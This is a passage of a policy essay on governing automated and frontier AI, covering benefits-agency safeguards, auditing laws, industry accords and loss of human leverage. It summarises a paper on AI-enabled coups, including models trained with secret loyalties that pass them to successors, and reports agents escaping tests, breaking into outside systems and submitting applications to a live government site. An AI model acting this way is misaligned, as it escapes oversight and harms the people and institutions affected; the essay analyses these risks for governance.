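| Part of the design | Form of control | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and appeal | Oversight | If a claimant challenges a refusal, a trained official must decide the claim again within ten working days. The claimant can then appeal to a tribunal, which publishes its decisions |
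| A price on error | Competition | The agency pays claimants $300 for each wrongful refusal, on top of what it owes them. The company that supplies the system earns less as its measured error rate rises, and can lose the contract to a rival |
| A claimants' and caseworkers' body | Mutual supervision | Six recent claimants, paid and chosen by lot, sit with six caseworkers whom their colleagues elect. Seven votes suspend the system |
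| Random re-decision | Contrived randomness | Officials decide 500 randomly chosen claims afresh each quarter without seeing the machine's answer |

Claimants and caseworkers would have to help write these rules and get replies to their objections. Otherwise the design would be clumsy only in its content, because the people it affects would have had no part in discussing it.

### Whether human reviewers correct machines

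The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as machinery. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, with exceptions.

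The AI Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote. A benefits agency should therefore apply its safeguards to every automated decision, whether or not the software counts as AI.

The evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

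Office workers can be just as deferential. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could overrule it, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The software may sometimes have been right, but busy staff also had little reason to spend time disagreeing with it.

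A study of child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers a period when a technical fault produced some incorrect risk scores. The staff who screened calls were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about each family, which probably helped.

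Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone outperformed people.

So requiring an official to sign every decision would add little to the agency's design. It makes more sense for officials to review the refusals that claimants challenge, because a claimant can supply information the machine didn't have, such as a missing letter from a landlord. The reviewer should read the file before seeing the machine's answer and have enough time to reach her own view. If the agency expects her to clear 80 files a day, she will in practice agree with the machine.

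### Putting a price on mistakes

Charging the agency for its mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them as well as correct them, but the effect depends on which mistakes it is charged for. If the agency pays only for wrongful refusals, it can save money by approving almost everybody. If it loses money only for paying people who don't qualify, it has a reason to refuse anyone whose papers are incomplete.

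The American food assistance programme SNAP shows how this can go wrong. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits from the 2028 fiscal year. The rate counts households that received too much or too little but leaves out those that a state wrongly turned away, so a state could lower its rate by refusing difficult cases.

States have also had a reason to misreport their error rates, because low rates could earn a bonus. Virginia, Wisconsin and Texas were among those that paid to settle federal allegations of manipulating their rates. The housing agency's supplier should therefore have no part in measuring its own accuracy, and its fee should fall when it makes either kind of mistake.

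Competition also has a limited role here, since claimants can't switch to another benefits agency and only the suppliers face rivals. The agency would need to own its records and be able to move them to a new system, because a supplier that knows it can't be replaced has less to fear from a lower score.

### A body that can suspend the system

Workers have won some influence over AI through collective agreements. A contract at the news organisation Politico requires 60 days' notice and negotiation before management introduces AI that substantially changes journalists' work. Management introduced AI tools anyway, including one that summarised live political events in 2024. In November 2025, more than a year after the first summaries appeared, an arbitrator ruled that management had broken the agreement.

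In July 2025, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified an agreement covering work on video games. It requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Companies therefore can't use the replicas to produce new material while the actors refuse to work.

Both groups could bargain because employers needed them, and neither agreement covers people who use a public service. Welfare claimants have much less bargaining power, and a case in Amsterdam shows the limits of giving them only an advisory role. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reported in 2025 that the city had consulted a council that included benefit recipients about Smart Check, a system that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. The council's members objected to the project, but the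 city ran a live trial anyway. It dropped the system after the trial found biased results and no clear improvement over caseworkers.

Amsterdam deserves credit for stopping, and a trial is a reasonable way to test an objection, but the officials who wanted the system also decided whether to continue it. In the illustrative agency, the claimants' and caseworkers' body could order the suspension itself. It would have six members from each group and need seven votes to act, so neither group could act without persuading at least one member of the other. The seven-vote requirement matters because caseworkers may want to protect their jobs, while many claimants may prefer a quick machine to a slow official.

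Suspension can also hurt the people it should protect, because families wait for their rent money if nobody is available to decide claims by hand. The agency would need to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims and continue existing payments during a suspension. The body could give written reasons for a suspension and let it lapse after 30 days unless seven members voted to renew it. The agency could ask a tribunal to lift it sooner.

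### What 500 fresh decisions reveal

Suppose the officials who decide the 500 random claims reach a different answer from the machine in 10 of them. The estimated disagreement rate is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500, or about 0.0063. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval by the normal approximation runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%.

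A 2% disagreement rate means about 2,000 disagreements across 100,000 decisions, though the true number could plausibly be between 800 and 3,200. That range is a rough approximation because it rests on only ten cases. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 1,100 to 3,600 disagreements.

This uncertainty affects the other parts of the design. If the supplier lost $100 for each estimated error, its penalty would be $200,000, but the interval would extend from about $80,000 to $320,000, which would give the supplier grounds to dispute it. Four quarterly samples with the same result would give 40 disagreements in 2,000 claims and a narrower interval of 1.4% to 2.6%, so it would be fairer to adjust the fee once a year. If the next quarter's sample contained only five disagreements, the agency shouldn't announce that errors had halved, because chance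 could easily explain the change.

A disagreement isn't necessarily the machine's mistake either, since officials also make mistakes and some rules are vague. The agency could give each file to two officials separately to see how often they disagree. If they disagree in about 2% of cases, the agency may need clearer rules more than a better machine. A senior panel could decide which answer was correct for each of the ten disputed claims, without knowing which one came from the machine, and the agency would then correct any wrong decisions.

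A low overall error rate can also hide serious harm to one group. Suppose 5% of claimants are disabled and the machine gets 10% of their claims wrong. That would be 500 wrong decisions a quarter. But a random sample of 500 would include only about 25 disabled claimants, and there is a 7% chance all 25 decisions would be correct. The agency should therefore take larger samples from groups it has reason to worry about, and the claimants' and caseworkers' body could help choose those groups.

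### Taking the parts away one at a time

Without human review and appeal, the agency could learn a lot about its errors but do little for the people harmed by them. If eight of the ten disagreements were wrongful refusals, the agency would correct those eight, but about 1,600 people in the full 100,000 would have lost money they were entitled to. The supplier would pay its penalty and the body might suspend the system, but a family the system had already refused would still have no rent money.

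Without a price on error, the agency would have a financial incentive to delegate as much as possible. Managers would see how much they saved on salaries, while claimants would bear most of the losses from mistakes. Appeals would still correct individual decisions, as tribunals did under Robodebt, but the agency could treat a few thousand appeals as a normal expense and leave the system unchanged.

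Without the claimants' and caseworkers' body, people could find a serious fault and still be unable to stop it. This is roughly what happened in Australia, where recipients, staff and tribunal members all raised problems well before November 2019. The agency might eventually act because of financial penalties, but managers could decide that paying them was cheaper than admitting a mistake. The body would also notice harms that no accuracy score includes, such as a refusal letter that is correct but that nobody can understand.

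Without random re-decision, the agency would have to rely on complaints to find errors. If only 5% of those 1,600 people appealed, it would hear from 80 of them and might conclude that the machine was nearly perfect. The supplier's fee would also have to depend on successful appeals, and both the supplier and the agency could make the figures look better by lengthening the appeal form.

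## Combining rules, markets and grassroots voice when influence concentrates

The housing agency could replace its AI supplier, and a tribunal could overrule the agency. Few people have similar power over the companies that build frontier models. Checking an organisation's individual decisions does little good if it can ignore the result, so a remedy for concentrated influence has to give other people some power over the organisation itself.

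### How influence over AI concentrates

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power from specialised chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A new Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed that today. Analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Influence could stay concentrated even then, since five companies could train 40 models each.

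Companies need money to buy compute, which favours those that can raise a lot. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such sale in history. A listing spreads ownership among many people, though someone with ten shares has no practical say over which models the company trains.

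Data can reinforce a lead. A company with many users sees where its product fails and can improve it, which attracts more users.

Secrecy makes all this harder to challenge. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of tests, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. A company can also use its best model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do.

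Governments can concentrate influence further by relying on a few suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a September 2026 US executive order that revamps America.gov so that people can find federal services through an AI chatbot. The chatbot may save people a lot of searching, but whoever controls it will influence what they learn about their entitlements.

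### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses an extreme outcome. Plotters have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who might refuse, and AI could let a small group manage without them. The paper identifies three ways this could become possible.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The systems would have no reason to hesitate over an illegal order unless somebody had designed them to.

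Someone inside an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If that model helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought those later models would be using systems loyal to him without knowing it.

A company that automated its own AI research might pull far ahead of everyone else. Its leaders would have exclusive access to AI that outperformed any government's hackers, strategists and weapons designers, and they wouldn't need to hire people who might object or talk to a journalist.

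In all three cases the AI does what somebody wants, so a test of whether it obeys its developer would miss the danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

This analysis concerns a threat that has not yet appeared. It assumes AI that can do nearly everything plotters now need people for. A government with a similar model could use it to defend itself. The plotters would also have to trust their AI completely, and few people would be left to restrain it if it misbehaved. The argument about secret loyalties seems the hardest to dismiss, because one dishonest group with access to training would be enough, and outsiders still have no reliable way to inspect what a model has learned.

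### Public authority

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. But according to Particle News, the audits check whether companies meet their own safety commitments. A company may therefore pass more easily by promising less.

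Another weakness is that the auditor depends on the company for income. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Under the Illinois law, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, although screening for conflicts should help.

Licensing lets officials act earlier, because a company needs their permission before it trains or releases a model. It works only if the officials understand what they are approving, and the people who understand it best mostly work for the companies applying.

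Large enough fines give companies a reason to obey. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of global turnover, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*. Greenberg Traurig puts the maximum in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the EU law, but the $3 million maximum in Illinois is only about half an hour of its sales.

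Officials typically fail because they depend on the companies for information. Whistleblowers can correct this by telling an auditor what a company left out. Whistleblowers help less when the officials themselves are gathering power, as in the head-of-state scenario. Courts and rival suppliers matter more in that case.

### Markets

Competition authorities can block mergers or force a dominant company to deal with its rivals. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. That ruling came almost five years after the Justice Department sued, and AI companies can transform a market in that time.

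Competition law also offers little remedy when four companies compete fiercely but are each too powerful. Their rivalry may even lead them to take more risks. Public authorities can correct this by setting a minimum safety standard for all of them, so that no company loses business by being careful.

Open-weight models disperse control more quickly. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't raise the price, cut off a customer it dislikes or quietly change how existing copies behave. Outside researchers can also examine the model for hidden behaviour. But a user can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Officials could address part of this problem by testing models before release, but testing wouldn't stop a company from releasing last year's model and keeping its best one for itself.

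A government can instead pay for compute and offer it to universities and small firms. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Such clusters will probably stay much smaller than those of the leading companies, and whoever allocates computing time may favour famous applicants. Letting community groups help set priorities and allocating a tenth of the time by lottery would reduce the risk of favouritism.

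If the law made AI companies carry insurance against harm to others, insurers would charge riskier companies more before anyone was hurt. American nuclear plants already have to carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a limit set by Congress. But insurers have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums, and the worst losses might exceed everything they own, so the state would have to set the minimum cover and decide who pays beyond it. Insurers would also receive no claim if a few people gained control of a market or a ministry without injuring anybody, so someone outside the insurance market has to point out that kind of loss.

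### Voice

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else does. SB 315 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. Employees can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office. In California, according to Wilson Sonsini, they can sue an employer who retaliates. These protections make secret loyalties riskier to arrange, because a single engineer could expose them. But anonymity offers little protection in a team of five, and a report has no effect unless an official with the power to investigate reads it.

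Employees can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A law binding every supplier would have had a wider effect, but legislators would have had to agree with the staff to pass it.

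Citizens' assemblies bring in people who don't work for AI companies. The organisers choose members by lot, give them evidence from several sides and ask for recommendations. Belgium held a 60-member assembly on AI in 2024, but its conclusions were only advisory. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because parliament took up its recommendation and called a referendum, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. To have a similar effect, an assembly on AI would need a government or parliament that had to respond to it.

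When data centres need local consent, residents can withhold it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer went ahead with plans on county land outside the city. Because companies can seek out the most willing authority, residents need common state or national standards as well as a local vote. Residents' concerns may also be about water, which gives them no particular reason to ask who controls the AI.

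People with no formal role can sue. TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that in November 2026 organisations led by the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing more powerful systems. A court may well refuse such a broad request, but the companies still have to answer the claim.

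### Where the instruments conflict

Open models conflict with licensing. A licence is useful only if officials can withdraw it, and nobody can recall weights that a million people have downloaded. Officials who take licensing seriously will therefore want to restrict open releases, but those restrictions leave everyone more dependent on the companies that hold licences.

Strict licensing can also entrench those companies because compliance takes up a smaller share of their revenue. If it cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from rivals, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).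 SB 315 addresses this problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The exemption is sensible for most small firms, but it would also cover a start-up with billions in investment, a very capable model and no product to sell yet.

The medicine company described earlier shows why it can be worth looking for another option. Publishing the weights of its AI would end the directors' monopoly, but someone might also use the model to design a poison. A licence might keep the model safe but leave the same dozen people in charge.

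A clumsy alternative would keep the weights on secure computers and make the company sell time on them to rivals and public laboratories at a regulated price. Inspectors would screen requests for dangerous compounds. A board of patients and representatives of the countries that buy the medicines could demand reasons for a refusal and challenge it before a tribunal. The company would still make money, but it couldn't choose its customers. This design is hypothetical and has drawbacks. The inspectors would gain considerable power, and rivals might not want to reveal their research to whoever runs the computers.

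### Testing the arrangements that exist

To judge whether existing arrangements are clumsy, it helps to ask who was heard, who has to respond to whom, and who can block a decision. The EU's arrangements are the strongest on paper. Nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, contributed to its code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026 and can demand documents, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. The office can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

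The office has so far mostly asked questions. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and it sent more questions in early November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that her staff had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Requiring companies to answer questions is of limited use when they lack that information. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

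Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. That is a reasonable way to deal with escapes, but it would still leave out a company that keeps a powerful model securely in-house and uses it to get ahead, which is the case that worries Davidson and colleagues.

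The American government can also put pressure on European enforcement. President Trump threatened retaliatory tariffs when the EU fined Google €890 million in July, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It does well at holding companies accountable. They must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. Illinois may also have to defend SB 315 in court, because the US Justice Department has a new task force to coordinate its lawsuits over AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence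 Task Force* (2026). The task force takes over the work of an earlier group created to challenge state AI laws.

Two California bills address the auditors. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This scheme resembles the individualist route to clumsiness if the bodies compete to be trusted, but they might compete to be lenient instead. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. That would give outsiders a way to hold auditors accountable, which SB 315 and the White House accord could both use.

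The accord is the weakest of these arrangements. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and doesn't name the auditors.

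It has progressed a little since then. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but a board can still choose not to act on an unfavourable audit.

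The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations for a report in early 2027. It has also told developers to disclose incidents immediately, although the detailed practices that federal agencies published a few days later were voluntary. The instruction followed an incident described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during tests. Anthropic reported the incident itself.

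The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, and in October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It can also seek orders that go beyond fines, as in a 2021 settlement that made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms developed from users' pictures. But consumer law deals with deceptive or unfair treatment, and a company can gain far too much power while being honest with every customer. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he investigates the companies while helping to lead a body whose aims include American leadership in AI.

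Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the FTC's inquiry extends to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Investigators may have good reason to want its records. But if evaluators come to expect legal trouble whenever they work closely with a company, fewer may volunteer to do so.

The grades below are rough judgements, and someone else could reasonably move several of them up or down.

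| Arrangement | Who was heard | Who has to answer | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Good: companies, academics and campaigners | Good: companies, to the AI Office | Partial: the Commission, if the Act applies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partial: those who reached the legislature | Good: companies, to auditors, officials and staff | Poor: officials can seek fines |
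| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Partial: those who reached the legislature | Partial: certified companies, to private bodies | Poor: developers can go without a certificate |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Partial: those who reached the legislature | Partial: auditors, to the state | Poor: it gives no power over models |
| White House accord | Poor: the president and six companies | Partial: companies, to auditors and their own directors | Poor: nobody outside the company |
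| FTC inquiry | Poor: an investigation has no public side | Good: companies, to the FTC | Partial: the FTC, through orders |

Most of these arrangements hold companies accountable, but hardly any do the same for officials. None has a good grade for the power to block plans, which made Arsenal and the authorities in Nocera Inferiore look for better ones. None gives fatalists a role. That is awkward for a government that wants public trust, because 64% of American adults in a poll CBS News cites thought AI was developing too fast.

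### A pluralist plan for culture

If a few companies' models came to write most of a country's songs and advise its lonely people, the change wouldn't appear in an incident report. *Memetic Capture*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, is about this kind of influence. AI can displace people as makers of culture, as curators of what others see, and as companions with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo proposes a four-tier response.

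1. An index measures how much people still produce, select and take part in culture, and how diverse AI's output is.
2. Permanent assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot, set priorities that regulators must follow. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalised communities have guaranteed seats.
3. Regulators turn these priorities into enforceable standards. For example, a community could limit the use of its cultural material in training, and an AI companion would have to disclose that it is an AI.
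4. An international body coordinates the standards, with votes weighted by cultural diversity instead of wealth.

New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, because an assembly that meets in 18-month cycles can't catch up with them afterwards. This requirement gives the plan real power to block releases, which most of the arrangements above lack, but it could also favour large companies that can afford to wait.

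The diversity measure is weaker than it looks. It divides the entropy of AI's output, a measure of how evenly the output spreads across categories, by the entropy of human culture. Suppose a country has ten equally common artistic traditions, so its entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. AI output split evenly among only four of them has an entropy of 2 bits, and 2 ÷ 3.32 is about 0.60. A legal minimum of 0.6 would allow AI output to omit six of the ten traditions. Sahoo correctly proves that the minimum prevents a complete monoculture, but the minimum rules out only that worst case. The assemblies would need to check both the score and which traditions are missing.

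*Memetic Capture* is pluralist about cultural communities, whereas cultural theorists are pluralist about solidarities, the several ways of organising that each community contains. An assembly might have to decide whether an AI companion may operate in a minority language. In one village, the elders want only a version they have approved, a shopkeeper wants to choose for herself, and a neighbourhood group thinks people should visit one another instead. A widower who stopped asking for company years ago doesn't go to the meeting. If an elder represents the village, the assembly hears only one of these four perspectives.

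A designer can just as easily make the opposite mistake of representing all four solidarities but leaving out other regions and linguistic minorities. For example, an assembly could contain an official, a trader, a campaigner and someone who has given up on politics, all from the capital and speaking the majority language. A designer who checked only for the four solidarities wouldn't notice the problem.

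The difference also affects how people settle disagreements. Where communities' values conflict, Sahoo would let them have different rules and opt out of the common ones. This is a fair way to protect a small language from a large one. But groups that each follow their own rules don't have to answer one another, so the result could be a set of elegant solutions side by side. Opting out also works poorly against concentration, since a village that rejects a national standard still lives in a world where one company trains the models everyone uses. Sahoo comes closer to clumsiness when he wants communities to write accounts of harms that are hard to measure, and regulators to respond formally to each account.

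Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture an assembly, and that asking a community for its values can fix an identity its members still dispute. Guaranteed seats increase the second risk if the same sort of person always fills them. The organisers could keep the seats but recruit people from different settings within each community, such as a council office, a market, a volunteer group and a benefits queue.

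## Whether the combination survives the loss of human leverage

Members of an assembly, claimants on the housing agency's body and patients on the medicine company's board can change a decision only if those making it have a reason to listen to them. AI could remove the reason to listen to officials, traders and campaigners at about the same time. Rules, markets and grassroots voice would then fail together, and none could compensate for the others.

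### Why the checks could fail together

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt a similar hope, that the economy, culture and the state will restrain one another.

Influence between government, business and culture can harm people as easily as it protects them. A company can lobby the government that regulates it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns that make replacing them seem normal.

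Yet people eventually undid much of what the tobacco companies had achieved. Doctors published evidence, American states sued, governments raised taxes, and smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to around 11%. This worked because the doctors, courts and voters didn't depend on the companies. It would have been much harder if the companies had supplied the doctors' research tools, the courts' clerks and the voters' news.

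Another reason is that using one system to restrain another can shift the problem from one to the other without solving it. Suppose an accountant loses her job to AI, and the government taxes AI profits to pay her a basic income. She may be as comfortable as before, but if she emigrated, the government would now save money instead of losing it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens. They see the same problem in culture, where a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what those people read.

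Depending on the state doesn't always make people powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. However, pensioners vote in countries that still need workers, and those workers expect to retire. Governments might not be so careful if nearly everyone lived on a state payment and hardly anyone funded it.

The remaining reason is that every system faces the same incentives to adopt AI. Companies resist regulation that would reduce their profits, states compete with one another to develop AI, and some people already campaign to reduce the stigma of relationships with AI companions. A union or campaign group would face similar pressure. If its opponents can produce a thousand pages of legal argument overnight, it will probably want an AI system to answer them.

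Rules, markets and protest are much less useful as backups for one another if they share a weakness. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if there is a 15% chance that AI adoption disables all three at once, they fail together at least 15% of the time, even though each one's overall chance of failing is still 20%.

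The argument doesn't transfer perfectly to clumsy solutions, because every economy contains hierarchies, cooperatives and people who have given up, as well as individualists. So the economy, culture and the state could stop restraining one another while people within each still disagreed. But disagreement changes a decision only if the people who disagree have some leverage.

### What each kind of leverage depends on

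Thompson and Verweij's claim that excluded people eventually force their way back in assumes that they can still hurt whoever excluded them. People have been able to do this by striking, disobeying, and withholding taxes and purchases. AI would have to replace something different to make each of these ineffective.

A strike works when an employer can't get the work done without the strikers. AI could defeat a strike by keeping the business going until the strikers' savings run out, even if it does the work less well than they do. Covering for insurance clerks might take only software, but covering for nurses would also take machines that can wash and lift a patient.

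Workers' leverage may rise before it falls. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task. A union that judges its strength by its members' pay might therefore think it is strongest shortly before it loses its power.

Citizens have leverage because the government needs a population that earns money and mostly pays its taxes voluntarily, even though few people threaten to withhold them. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide about four fifths of federal revenue. To replace this money, AI would have to generate enough profit, and the government would have to be able to tax those profits. A country that buys its AI from foreign companies might lose the wages without gaining the profits. Its government would still need revenue from its citizens, but they would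 have less income to tax.

A boycott works when a company needs its customers' money and those customers can shop elsewhere. It would stop working if companies could earn enough from other businesses, from governments or from AI systems with their own budgets. Households on a basic income could still boycott a supermarket, so redistribution would preserve some of this leverage. But they could do little to a company that only sells computing power to other companies.

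To make disobedience harmless, AI would have to replace the soldiers, police officers and clerks who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces can also restrain a government by standing aside while others overthrow it, and that better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. The power to disobey may be the last kind of leverage to disappear, because replacing these people takes robots and weapons as well as software. But, as in the coup scenarios, a ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. Designers could build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but that restraint would depend on whoever could retrain them.

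Elections might continue after humans lose their leverage, but they remove a government only if it leaves office when it loses. One reason governments leave is that soldiers and officials would stop obeying them if they stayed.

If all four kinds of leverage stopped working, exclusion could become permanent. More likely, some people would lose their leverage long before others. Electricians, for example, might still be able to stop a data centre long after translators had lost their leverage. Some excluded people could then force their way back, but which ones would depend on how hard their work was to automate, and that has little to do with whose view a policy had left out.

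### What oil revenue did to governments

Political scientists disagree about what oil revenue does to rentier states, the nearest real example of governments that can do without their citizens' taxes.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the common view that oil keeps dictators in power. Earlier researchers had mostly compared different countries over a few decades, so other differences between the countries, such as their history, could explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed changes within countries, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for natural resources to hold back democracy. By their count, 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

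Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of harm before the 1970s, but a large effect since about 1980. Since then, dictatorships without significant oil income had become democracies at more than twice the rate of those with at least $100 of it per person. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high. They also objected to the count of 53 countries because it had no comparison group. Many oil states had become slightly more democratic, but other countries had democratised much more.

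Their explanation is that a few international companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. On this account, oil started to protect dictators once the money went to the state.

Ross's later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Critics suspect that bad government leads to more oil production rather than the reverse, but Ross cites evidence that companies explore less in badly governed countries. Some researchers find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a smaller group thinks it depends on a country's wealth and institutions. Ross is himself a participant in the debate he reviews, and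 almost all the evidence is observational.

The oil evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about dictatorships that become rich from AI than to expect democracies to collapse. It may also understate the danger, since rentier states still need soldiers and clerks.

The timing that Andersen and Ross found also creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to tax AI. If the profits stay with a few companies, those companies gain influence, but if the state collects the profits, it starts to look like an oil state after 1980. One way to reduce both problems would be to pay part of the money directly to citizens and make the government ask for some of it back through ordinary taxes.

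Alaska has tried the first half of this, paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. So even a popular dividend in a democracy can depend on what the government decides it can afford.

### Would people become fatalists?

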